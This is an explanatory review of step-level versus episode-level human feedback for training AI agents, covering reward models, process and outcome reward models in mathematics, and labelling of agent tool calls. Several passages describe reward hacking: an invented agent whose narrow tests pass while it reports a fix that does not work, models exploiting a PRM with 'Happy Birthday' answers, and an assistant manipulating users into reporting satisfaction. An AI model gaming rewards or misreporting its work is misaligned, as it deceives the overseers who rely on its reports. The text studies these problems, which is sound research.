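# Step-level and episode-level human feedback on multi-step AI agents

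## Two ways to judge what an agent did

Developers train AI agents partly on human ratings of what the agents did. A rater can judge one action at a time or a whole attempt at a task. The two formats take different amounts of work and let a rater notice different things, and they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same attempt.

### Agents, steps and trajectories

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, in which a program passes the model's output to tools such as a search engine or a command line and feeds the results back in until the task ends. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe older preference training as a single-step decision problem, in which one prompt gets one response and one score. An agent takes many steps. Its actions can change its environment,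 it sees only part of that environment, and the same action can have different results at different times. Some actions are also hard to undo. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProcessBench* that an agent can send a mistaken email or delete a file that somebody needed, whereas an error in a mathematical derivation can usually be corrected by going back.

A *step* is one action of the agent, usually a message or a tool call, together with the response it gets. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define it similarly in *MONA*, where a step ends when the agent receives a reward or response that it could take into account in what it does next. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to assign rewards in long tasks, also separates steps at tool calls, because each call changes the information available to the agent. The smaller units within a step are tokens, the word fragments that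 the model produces one by one. A *trajectory*, also called an episode or a run, is the full record of one attempt at a task, from instruction to final result. Its *horizon*, H, is the number of steps it contains.

The number of steps an agent takes varies a lot. Fan and colleagues collected 1,000 trajectories averaging about 8.5 steps each (8,509 in total), but successful runs on a question-answering task averaged 2.7 steps and failed runs on simulated customer service averaged 15.8. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives a longer usual range of 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites a software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

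### From a judgement to a change in the agent

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, can take thousands of hours of the agent's experience, far more than people can watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked people about less than 1% of what their agents did. They trained a second network, a *reward model*, to predict how people would judge the rest.

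Their reward model gives every step a number. To predict which of two stretches of behaviour a person will prefer, add up the numbers over each stretch to get the totals R(A) and R(B), and then compute

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

If clips A and B have equal totals, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it about 95%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works like the Elo ratings of chess players. Training adjusts the network until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, with a tie counting as half a choice for each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. When raters give marks instead of choices, the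 model simply learns to predict the mark.

Reinforcement learning then changes the agent. In REINFORCE, the oldest version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the agent makes several attempts and each attempt gets a score. Training makes actions more likely if they came from attempts that scored above some baseline, and less likely otherwise. The update uses only the scores, not the reasons for them. Zhang observes that if a whole run gets one score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of sound actions after it all receive the same penalty. Working out which steps caused a good or bad result is the *credit assignment* problem, the usual argument for having people judge single steps.

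### Step ratings, outcome labels and comparisons

A *step rating* is a judgement of one step. Fan and colleagues use three marks. An action gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, such as following a valid link to a page that happens to be down. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output or making up evidence. The 0 mark is there so that raters don't punish an agent for trying things out, which it has to do in unfamiliar surroundings.

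An *outcome label* is a single score or pass/fail mark that a person or an answer-checking program gives to a whole trajectory or its result. A *trajectory comparison* is a judgement of which of two whole trajectories for the same task is better. Raters can also score or compare *segments*, which contain several steps but not the full trajectory. Larger units require fewer labels. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes feedback on trajectories as very sparse relative to the number of states and actions, and as drastically reducing human effort.

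Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, describe the difference as two kinds of data. With step-level supervision, the record of a run contains the state, action and reward at each step, up to step H. With outcome supervision, the record still contains the states and actions but only the total reward, which they define as the sum of the step rewards. That definition suits their proofs and guarantees that a run made of high-scoring steps has a high total. Human ratings carry no such guarantee, because someone can approve of every step and still reject the run after seeing the result.

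Both formats are older than language-model agents. Step-by-step human reward goes back to interactive systems of the 2000s. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes how Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online world LambdaMOO, learned from its users' rewards, and how another agent learned in a virtual kitchen from a mixture of human and programmed reward. A year earlier, in *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people watch an agent play Tetris and score its actions. The agent learned to predict the scores and chose the action with the highest predicted score. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average, having learned an order of magnitude faster than the best agents without a trainer. Akrour and colleagues had people compare whole trajectories in 2012 and 2014. Christiano and colleagues later used clips of one or two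 seconds instead, and taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

### An invented example: the date parser

Step-level and episode-level feedback can lead to different judgments, as in this invented example. An agent is asked to fix a program's date parser, the code that converts written dates into a form the computer can use, after users complain that it fails.

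1. The agent reads the issue that the users filed.
2. It reads the parser's code.
3. It writes three tests. All three are valid, and all three use the same date format, as in 2026-12-05.
4. It changes the parser so that it handles that format.
5. It runs the tests, and they pass.
6. It reports success.

Each step is defensible. The parser still fails on dates in other formats, such as "5 December 2026".

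A step rater answers six questions. At step 3, the rater judges whether writing these tests was a correct action that brings the repair closer. A reasonable person may well say yes, since the tests are valid and writing tests before changing code is good practice. At step 5, the rater judges whether the agent was right to run the tests and whether it read the results properly, and the answer to both is yes. A trajectory rater who gives an outcome label judges only whether the agent repaired the parser. A rater who compares trajectories sees a second attempt beside this one, perhaps one that covers four formats but leaves one test failing, and says which is better. A rater who tries the parser on a few dates will prefer the second attempt, but one who reads only the closing messages may prefer the first.

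The example resembles an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which an agent writes tests and then the code to pass them. They use it to study multi-step reward hacking, where an undesired strategy scores well only by combining two or more steps, none of which is enough alone.

### Three separate choices

The designer of a feedback scheme has to choose which unit receives the label, how much of the trajectory the rater reads, and whether training adds up later scores or uses each score alone. Almost any combination of these choices is possible, so "steps versus trajectories" only loosely describes how schemes differ.

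A reward model can score a different unit from the one that was labeled. Christiano's raters compared clips, but the reward model learned to score every moment within them. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on solutions to grade-school problems, and both produced a score after each line of reasoning. For the *outcome reward model* (ORM), every line of a solution had the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. For the *process reward model* (PRM), each label recorded whether the steps so far were correct. Jia and colleagues point out that either kind of reward model can be built without labels of the matching kind, so a team that uses a process reward model may not have had anyone judge individual steps.

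Ratings also differ in how much the rater reads. An *isolated step rating* ignores how the step combines with earlier ones. A *history-aware step rating* comes from someone who has read and weighed everything before the step. At step 3 of the date-parser run, a rater judging the step in isolation sees three valid tests. A history-aware rater has also seen the issue and the code, and might notice that the parser is supposed to accept several formats and that the tests cover only one. Step raters can read even more. Uesato's annotators saw the complete solution next to a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, if there was one, and the step labels followed from that mark. But a label for a whole trajectory may involve no reading. The final answers in the same set of problems are whole numbers, so a program can grade a solution by matching the number, without checking the reasoning.

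People can misjudge an agent's behavior when they see too little context. Christiano and colleagues used real human comparisons of short clips to train an agent to play the Atari game Qbert. The agent never got past the first level, and they suspect that very short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

Researchers disagree about whether a rater also needs to see what happens after the step. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that judgements of single turns can mislead because an action's quality depends on what follows. A chatbot that answers a question directly usually looks better than one that asks for more details, but asking may be the better move if the chatbot lacks the information to answer well, and the rater can hardly tell without seeing how the conversation goes on. Their method therefore uses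 feedback that compares complete conversations. Knox and Stone had taken the opposite view, that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when scoring it, so the score can serve as a direct label on recent behaviour and the credit-assignment problem largely goes away. Their tasks were Tetris and a simulated car on a hill, where the trainer can see everything relevant on the screen. It is less clear that someone watching an agent write three tests could foresee the long-term effects as well.

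The remaining choice concerns training, and raters may never learn how the designer settled it. Let r(t) be the score of step t. Reinforcement learning ordinarily trains the action at step t towards

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …, up to step H,

where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 all later scores count in full. At γ = 0 each step answers only for its own score, which is *myopic optimisation*. Suppose that all six steps of the date-parser run get +1. With γ = 1 the action of writing the tests has a total of 4, its own point and three from the steps after it, including the one where the tests pass. With γ = 0 its total is 1. The rater did exactly the same work in both cases.

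Early designers chose very different discount factors (γ). *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) lists values from 0 for TAMER through 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for the virtual kitchen up to 0.99, while systems with a programmed reward seldom go below 0.9. Even the system with a γ of 0.99 discounted steeply, because it took a step every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value. With γ = 0, the scores can convey which action to take but not the goal behind it, and the trainer has to micromanage. With γ near 1, a trainer could in principle reward little more than reaching the goal and leave the route to the agent, but the learning problem becomes much harder.

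Four of these schemes combine the choices as follows.

| Scheme | What gets the label | What the rater sees | What training pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, TAMER | A recent action or short run of actions | The agent's behaviour so far, live | Each predicted score alone |
| Christiano and colleagues | A pair of short clips | Only the two clips | The sum of predicted scores |
| Uesato and colleagues, training with the PRM | Each step, by way of the first major mistake | The whole solution and a reference solution | Each step's score alone |
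| Shani and colleagues | A pair of whole conversations | Both conversations in full | Preference for the finished conversation |

In the Uesato scheme, the model proposes 96 candidates for the next step, keeps the one with the highest PRM score, and continues from there, so each step is in effect its own episode.

Comparisons between such schemes are hard to interpret when more than one column changes at once. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by scoring two agents in exactly the same way and changing only the training, so differences in what the agents learned cannot come from the labels. One agent learned from rewards passed back from the end of the episode to its beginning, and the other learned from each step's reward alone.

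## Step labels in mathematical reasoning

Most of the evidence on step ratings comes from mathematics. A language model writes out a solution line by line, and people or programs judge each line as a step. The model calls no tools and changes nothing outside its written solution, so the setting is simpler than an agent's.

### From marks to a score

Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution, meaning the first line that stated something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They treated every line before the mistake as correct, and the mistake and every line after it as incorrect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had annotators label lines as positive, neutral or negative. A line was positive if it was correct, reasonable and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct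 and easy to check but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The annotators knew the right final answer but had no reference solution, because a reference might have biased them towards one route. For all but about 5% of the labels, the task ended at the first negative line.

This is *first-error labelling*, and it makes the comparison with outcome labels simple. For a correct solution, both kinds of label give the same information, that every line is right. For a wrong solution, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake, while a first-error label also shows where the first one is. Without an answer key, the two kinds also take similar human effort, because a labeller has to look for mistakes to decide whether a solution is correct.

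Lightman and colleagues include a problem about a class of 30 students. On a test, 20 of them scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100, so the average is 84. A shortened version of a GPT-4 solution follows.

1. The average is the total of the scores divided by the number of students.
2. The total is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2.
3. That equals 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100.
4. 80 × 21 is 1,680, so the total is 1,680 + 720 + 100 = 2,500.
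5. 2,500 divided by 30 is 83.33.

Step 3 is wrong because it turns one of the two scores of 100 into an 80. Steps 4 and 5 add no new mistakes. A rater judging each step in isolation would approve both, since the arithmetic follows from step 3, while a history-aware rater would have to decide whether sound work on a wrong total counts as correct. First-error labelling avoids this question because the annotator marks steps 1 and 2 positive and step 3 negative, then moves on to the next solution.

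A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem and its solution and, after each step, outputs a probability p that the step is correct. Its training loss is −ln(p) for a step the annotator approved and −ln(1 − p) for a step the annotator rejected. Suppose the annotator approves the first two steps and rejects the third, and the PRM gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.70. The losses are 0.02, 0.04 and 1.20, so nearly all of the correction applies to step 3. An outcome reward model trained on the same solution would get the label "incorrect" after every step, including the two correct ones, and would need many other solutions to learn which step was wrong.

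Comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. This is usually either the product p(1) × p(2) × … × p(K), where K is the number of steps, or the minimum. Under either rule, a solution scores no higher than its worst step, however good the other steps are. Suppose the trained PRM scores the five steps above as 0.98, 0.96, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.30. The product is about 0.01 and the minimum is 0.10. A correct solution with scores of 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.96 has a product of 0.83 and a minimum of 0.95, so it ranks higher by both measures.

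Multiplying the step scores penalizes long solutions more than taking their minimum does. A solution of 20 steps that each score 0.97 has a product of 0.54, so it ranks below a three-step solution with scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.95, whose product is 0.77. Ranking by the minimum puts the longer solution first, because its lowest score is 0.97 rather than 0.85. The choice made little difference for Lightman and colleagues, who solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

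### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Judging the reasoning took some skill even at this level, and only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the entry test. The team later discarded the work of four of them, which left step labels for 1,560 solutions.

The study measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems with a wrong answer. *Trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems in which the written reasoning contains at least one wrong step, according to human raters. The model wrote 96 solutions for each problem, and either a majority vote on the final answer or a reward model chose among them.

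| What the model learned from | What chose among its solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
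| Scores from an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then scores from a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without reward models, final-answer error was nearly the same under outcome supervision (23.5%) and process supervision (22.3%). Outcome supervision required people to provide only one to four tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution. But process supervision here meant imitating solutions that people wrote, and nobody rated any steps. A closer test of the labels is to have an outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM) choose among the same model's solutions. Final-answer error was slightly lower with the PRM (14.1%) than with the ORM (14.8%).

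The reasoning differed more. Among models that started with no more than five worked examples in the prompt and trained directly on final answers, the best still had wrong reasoning behind 12.4% of its right answers. Training with a PRM's scores reduced this to 3.8%. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12, so a program that checks only the final number would mark the solution correct.

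These percentages are uncertain because the raters disagreed. Two raters judged 200 solutions per model, and the 12.4% is an average. It falls to 2.1% if both raters must see an error for it to count, and rises to 22.8% if one is enough. For the 3.8%, the range is 0.5% to 7.1%. The contrast also depends on how the model was trained first. A model that imitated human-written solutions before training on final answers had a trace error of 3.7% when an ORM chose among its solutions, so outcome training did not ruin reasoning that was already good.

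Annotators were least reliable at judging solutions with a right final answer, where checking the outcome can't reveal faulty reasoning. They agreed 87% of the time about whether the reasoning in these solutions was sound, but chance alone would produce most of that agreement (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.34). On the solutions used for training, they agreed 92% of the time about where the first mistake was. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer usually comes with a clear-cut mistake, whereas a faulty step on the way to a right answer can be subtle.

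Unexpectedly, the ORM's step scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time, even though it had learned only from final answers. The ORM probably learned to recognise sound reasoning because that is easier for the model than computing the answer internally. That would explain why training against the ORM gave a trace error of 5.5%, much closer to the PRM's result than to the result of training on final answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics.

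### PRM800K and the test of selection

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Their data set, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They mainly sent annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. They estimate that this selection reduces the number of labels needed for the same performance by a factor of 2.6. It also means that only 14% of the labelled solutions end in the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

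A fixed model, the generator, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model (PRM) and the outcome reward model (ORM) each picked the solution it scored highest, a method called *best-of-N selection*, and a program checked the final answer. The PRM's picks were right for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM clearly beat both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

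The two reward models had learned from different solutions, however. The ORM's training set was ten times as large and sampled at random, while the PRM's consisted mostly of selected wrong answers. So the team ran a smaller experiment in which the data were the same and only the labels differed. People could not have supplied enough labels for this, so the large PRM stood in for them. It labelled up to 200 solutions per problem, and smaller reward models learned from one of three signals:

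- the large PRM's label for each step, up to the first error
- a single label from the large PRM, "correct" only if it accepted every step
- a check of the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every size of data set, and the single label from the large PRM gave better results than the final-answer check. The step labels and the single label came from the same judge and agreed on whether each solution was correct, so the advantage of the step labels must come from showing where the error is. Lightman and colleagues explain this as easier credit assignment, since most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere and marking one more of them wrong adds little information. The experiment also suggests why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference in final answers. A small set of step labels and a large set of outcome labels lead to similar performance, and the difference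 grows with the number of step labels.

All of these results measure how well a PRM selects from finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the generator, so the 78.2% was achieved with a model that never learned from the PRM's scores. Training is a harder test, because the generator changes in response to the scores and can drift towards whatever the PRM overrates. Even without that pressure, the PRM missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each a different colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The generator counted five favourable outcomes out of 30 instead of ten, because it overlooked that Bob had two balls of the colour he received. The PRM accepted this step and the resulting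 answer of 1/6, although the correct answer is 1/3.

### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for step labels that a program could produce. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model, the completer, takes the solution up to and including the step being labeled and finishes it several times. A program then compares the final answer of each continuation, called a *rollout*, with the known answer. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout does, and 0 otherwise.

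Suppose a completer finishes the class-average solution eight times from step 2 and gets 84 seven times. Step 2 then has a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1. From step 3, most rollouts will carry the false total forward and end at 83.33. If one of the eight redoes the sum and gets 84, step 3 has a soft label of 0.125 but still has a hard label of 1, so it counts as correct even though a human annotator would mark it as a mistake.

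*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which reduces the computation the procedure needs by using binary search to find only the first error. The completer starts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any rollout succeeds, the error must be in the second half, and if none does, it is probably in the first. The search then splits that half again. A 16-step solution takes about four rounds of rollouts instead of 16. The team collected 1.5 million step labels this way without human annotation.

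Wang, Li and colleagues marked 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels from four rollouts matched their marks 86% of the time. More rollouts made the agreement worse, since each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step. When their PRM chose among 256 solutions to each of Lightman's 500 test problems, 44.5% of its picks were right, against 40.4% for an ORM. They also used the scores for reinforcement learning, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. A reward for each step raised the accuracy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while a reward only at the end raised it to 31.3%.

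After the PRM was used to train the model, though, it became worse than a majority vote at choosing among the model's answers. Before the reinforcement learning, its picks were correct on 37.3% of the 500 problems, compared with 35.1% for the majority vote. Afterwards, its picks were correct on 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for the majority vote. Wang, Li and colleagues think the original PRM was not good enough to supervise the stronger model.

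A rollout label measures the chance of success from a given point, which depends on the completer as well as on the step. GPT-4 solved one trigonometry problem in Lightman's data only once in a thousand attempts. If a correct opening line leaves those odds unchanged, eight rollouts from it will all fail more than 99% of the time, and the hard label will mark the line as wrong, although a person reading it would approve it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas a *value model*, a term from reinforcement learning, predicts how likely the solution is to reach the correct answer, and that rollouts produce data for a value model.

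The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, tested how much this matters by training PRMs on different kinds of step labels and evaluating them on two tasks. In the first, the PRM chose the best of eight solutions and was scored only on whether the chosen solution's final answer was correct. In the second, ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step or recognise that there was none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on flawless ones.

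| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Best of eight, average accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| A large language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |

The process reward model (PRM) trained on human labels was the best of the three at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but the worst at picking right answers. The gap in error-finding was wider on olympiad problems, where it scored 50.7 against 19.4 for the PRM trained on rollouts. All three PRMs were worse at picking right answers than a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The reversal between the two tasks makes sense because models often reach the right answer through flawed steps, so a PRM that doesn't penalize those steps picks more right answers than one that does. Best-of-N accuracy, the measure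 behind most of the early enthusiasm for PRMs, is therefore a poor guide to whether a PRM catches bad steps.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues improved their data by keeping only the solutions where the rollouts and the language-model judge placed the error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a process reward model (PRM) trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

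### DeepSeek-R1 and after

DeepSeek had taken part in Math-Shepherd, but it gave up PRMs when it trained its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, once a learned PRM supplies the reward, the model inevitably learns to exploit it, and retraining the PRM takes more computing power and complicates the process. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek used no learned reward model. Programs checked the final answer or ran the code, and a second rule rewarded the correct format.

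R1 solved 97.3% of Lightman's 500 test problems at the first attempt, whereas GPT-4 had reached 78.2% with a PRM choosing among 1,860 attempts at each problem. Only part of the improvement is due to the training method, because DeepSeek's earlier model V3, without this reasoning training, already solved 90.2%. The result shows that step labels are unnecessary for getting right answers to problems like these, but it is weaker evidence against PRMs in general. DeepSeek discusses PRMs in one paragraph, without figures, under the heading of unsuccessful attempts, and adds that its failures do not prove the approach unworkable. It also found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but said that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small for the extra computation.

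A high score on final answers does not show how much of the reasoning behind them is wrong. Uesato and colleagues had found that process supervision made the most difference to these reasoning errors. R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no constraint on the content of its reasoning, solved 95.9% of the problems, but its solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

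Step labels remain the main difficulty in work on PRMs. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) identifies the central challenge as getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation, much as Wang, Li and colleagues had in 2023. *SCAN* (2025) tries to clean up rollout labels, which it describes as noisy and computationally intensive to produce. PRIME avoids separate step labelling by deriving step rewards from outcome labels while the model trains, so no human judgment of individual steps enters the reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) proposes separate signals for whether a step is sound and whether it helps to reach the answer.

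Opinion has also moved against using PRMs as the main reward in training. *VeriGate* (2026) says they improve credit assignment and speed up learning, but calls naive reliance on them problematic because a model can exploit their errors. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to answer problems with "Happy Birthday", which its PRM scored highly. Outcome rewards based on a known correct answer are the hardest to game, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), but they can be used only where such an answer exists.

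First-error labelling can mark the wrong step. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a faulty step can look reasonable given everything before it, with the fault becoming apparent only in what follows. A checker that reads forwards then accepts the faulty step and rejects a later one. They prove that no rule that judges each step only against the preceding text can always find where the reasoning breaks down. They propose checking both whether each step follows from what came before and whether the next step can build on it. By this argument, even a history-aware rater will sometimes approve the faulty step unless the rater also sees what came next.

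### Why mathematics suited step labels

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) calls it an open question whether process supervision carries over from mathematics to fields such as medicine, law and biology, where the steps of reasoning are less clear and errors are more ambiguous. Features specific to mathematics explain much of the method's success in that field.

Each line of a mathematical solution makes a claim that someone with the right training can check against the problem and the lines above it. Uesato and colleagues note that if the final answer is wrong, the reasoning must contain an error, because the answer is itself the last step. A competent rater who approves every line has therefore approved the result. Approving every step of the date-parser run would not guarantee a working parser, since all six steps are defensible and the parser still fails.

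Steps in a mathematical solution also have no side effects, so an annotator loses little by stopping at the first mistake. If an agent's third action is a mistake and its seventh deletes a customer's records, an annotator who stops at the third misses the more serious mistake. Rollouts also depend on steps having no side effects. A completer can restart a solution from any line any number of times, but restarting an agent's run from step 3 requires restoring every file, account and inbox to its state at that step.

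Finally, most errors in a calculation lead to a wrong answer, though the face-mask solution is an exception. A final-answer check therefore penalises most bad reasoning without anyone reading it, which helps to explain how an ORM could learn to recognise sound steps and why rollout labels agree with people as often as they do. Uesato and colleagues expect the link between bad reasoning and bad results to be weaker in other kinds of work, where bad behaviour can improve the measured result. Their example is an assistant that manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied. A rollout label would give the manipulative step a high score because the step makes a good final rating more likely.

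## Rating the individual tool calls of an agent

When the steps are tool calls, raters can no longer judge each one by checking whether it follows from the previous steps, because a sensible call may fail, a well-formed call may do lasting damage, and a search may not prove useful until ten steps later. Researchers have written labelling rules for these cases, and how well raters agree depends heavily on what the rules require them to do.

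### Exploration, damage and delayed value

Fan and colleagues give reasonable exploration a neutral mark, but neutral steps are hard to recognise. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a set of human labels on agents that operate desktop software by clicking and typing, largely leaves out redundant actions. Its annotators found them much less harmful than wrong actions and considerably harder to identify reliably. They instead labelled 346 key actions: 182 good ones that help a lot without being obvious choices, and 164 bad ones that look reasonable but seriously reduce the chance of success.

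The two schemes also define a correct step differently. *CUARewardBench* counts an action as correct if it makes success more likely and wrong if it makes success less likely, which is close to what a value model estimates in mathematics. Fan and colleagues also require a correct step to be factually right, given what the agent knew at the time.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) do not penalise an agent's conduct for obstacles outside its control, such as a login page or a sold-out product, but they do penalise avoidable mistakes, such as giving up after one failed attempt. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past the login page can therefore earn full marks for its conduct, even though the user doesn't get the product.

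Actions that cannot be undone may do damage that has little to do with the task. For example, an agent that buys the right product may also buy a warranty nobody asked for. Rosset and colleagues score runs against criteria that a model writes before it sees the run, and these criteria can't anticipate every unwanted purchase. Their automated verifier therefore goes through the finished run a second time to look for side effects. Step ratings have an advantage here because buying the warranty is itself a step, so someone has to rate it.

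Steps whose value is delayed are harder for a step rater to judge. Fan and colleagues observe that the usefulness of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent does or doesn't use the evidence it found. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case, in which simulated characters rate the importance of each of their memories and these ratings affect which memories they recall later. At each decision, a person chose the best of three candidate outputs or wrote a better one. For the importance ratings, people chose the model's top choice only 29.3% of the time, slightly less than the 33% expected by chance. Only one person made each choice, so the study has no data on whether a second person would have agreed.

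### Carrying an error forward

Fan and colleagues had five language models attempt each of 200 tasks from four existing benchmarks. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, GAIA requires web research, BFCL tests calls to software functions, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service.

Annotators of mathematical solutions could stop at the first mistake, but an agent may recover from a mistake or move on to an unrelated part of the task, so Fan and colleagues had every step labelled. Under their *error-propagation rule*, every later step that depends on a wrong step also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or starts a subtask that doesn't depend on it. Under their instructions for model judges, a judge should use only the information available to the agent at that point, to avoid hindsight, and repeating a failed call unchanged usually turns a 0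 into a −1.

In this invented example, it is 5 December, and a customer wants to return a pair of headphones. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. The middle column takes the agent's earlier conclusions as given, and the last column applies the error-propagation rule.

| Step | Rated on its own | Error carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent finds the order. | +1 | +1 |
| 2. It opens the courier's tracking page, which times out. | 0 | 0 |
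| 3. It sends the same request again, with the same result. | −1 | −1 |
| 4. It looks in the shop's database, which gives the delivery date as 3 November. | +1 | +1 |
| 5. It tells the customer that the parcel arrived on 23 November and can be returned. | −1 | −1 |
| 6. It refunds the price to the customer's card. | +1 | −1 |
| 7. It emails a return label. | +1 | −1 |
| 8. It updates the customer's phone number, as the customer also asked. | +1 | +1 |

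The refund at step 6 is the right amount for the right order, and would have been correct if the parcel had arrived on 23 November. When the error is carried forward, competent work based on a false premise gets no credit, and the number of approved steps falls from five to three. The first error ends at step 4 because the agent tries something else there, and step 8 gets +1 because the phone number has nothing to do with the delivery date.

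The scale doesn't measure severity. Repeating the request at step 3 wasted a few seconds, while the refund at step 6 may permanently cost the shop money, but both get −1. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had annotators grade the impact of each error as low, medium or high. Formatting errors and ignored instructions made up nearly 42% of the 841 errors they found, and many of these had little impact.

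Rosset and colleagues chose the opposite rule. They write their criteria so that one early mistake does not lose the agent points under several headings, so the misread date would count once. This gives a fairer count of separate mistakes. Fan and colleagues' rule is suited to avoiding rewards for actions that only made sense because of an earlier error.

### Good steps in bad runs

The labels show how poorly a single verdict on a run describes its steps.

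| Task set | Wrong steps in successful runs | Wrong steps in failed runs | Correct steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.0% | 64.6% | 25.5% |
| GAIA | 12.4% | 62.6% | 27.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 8.0% | 48.0% | 47.3% |
| BFCL | 3.8% | 31.9% | 64.3% |

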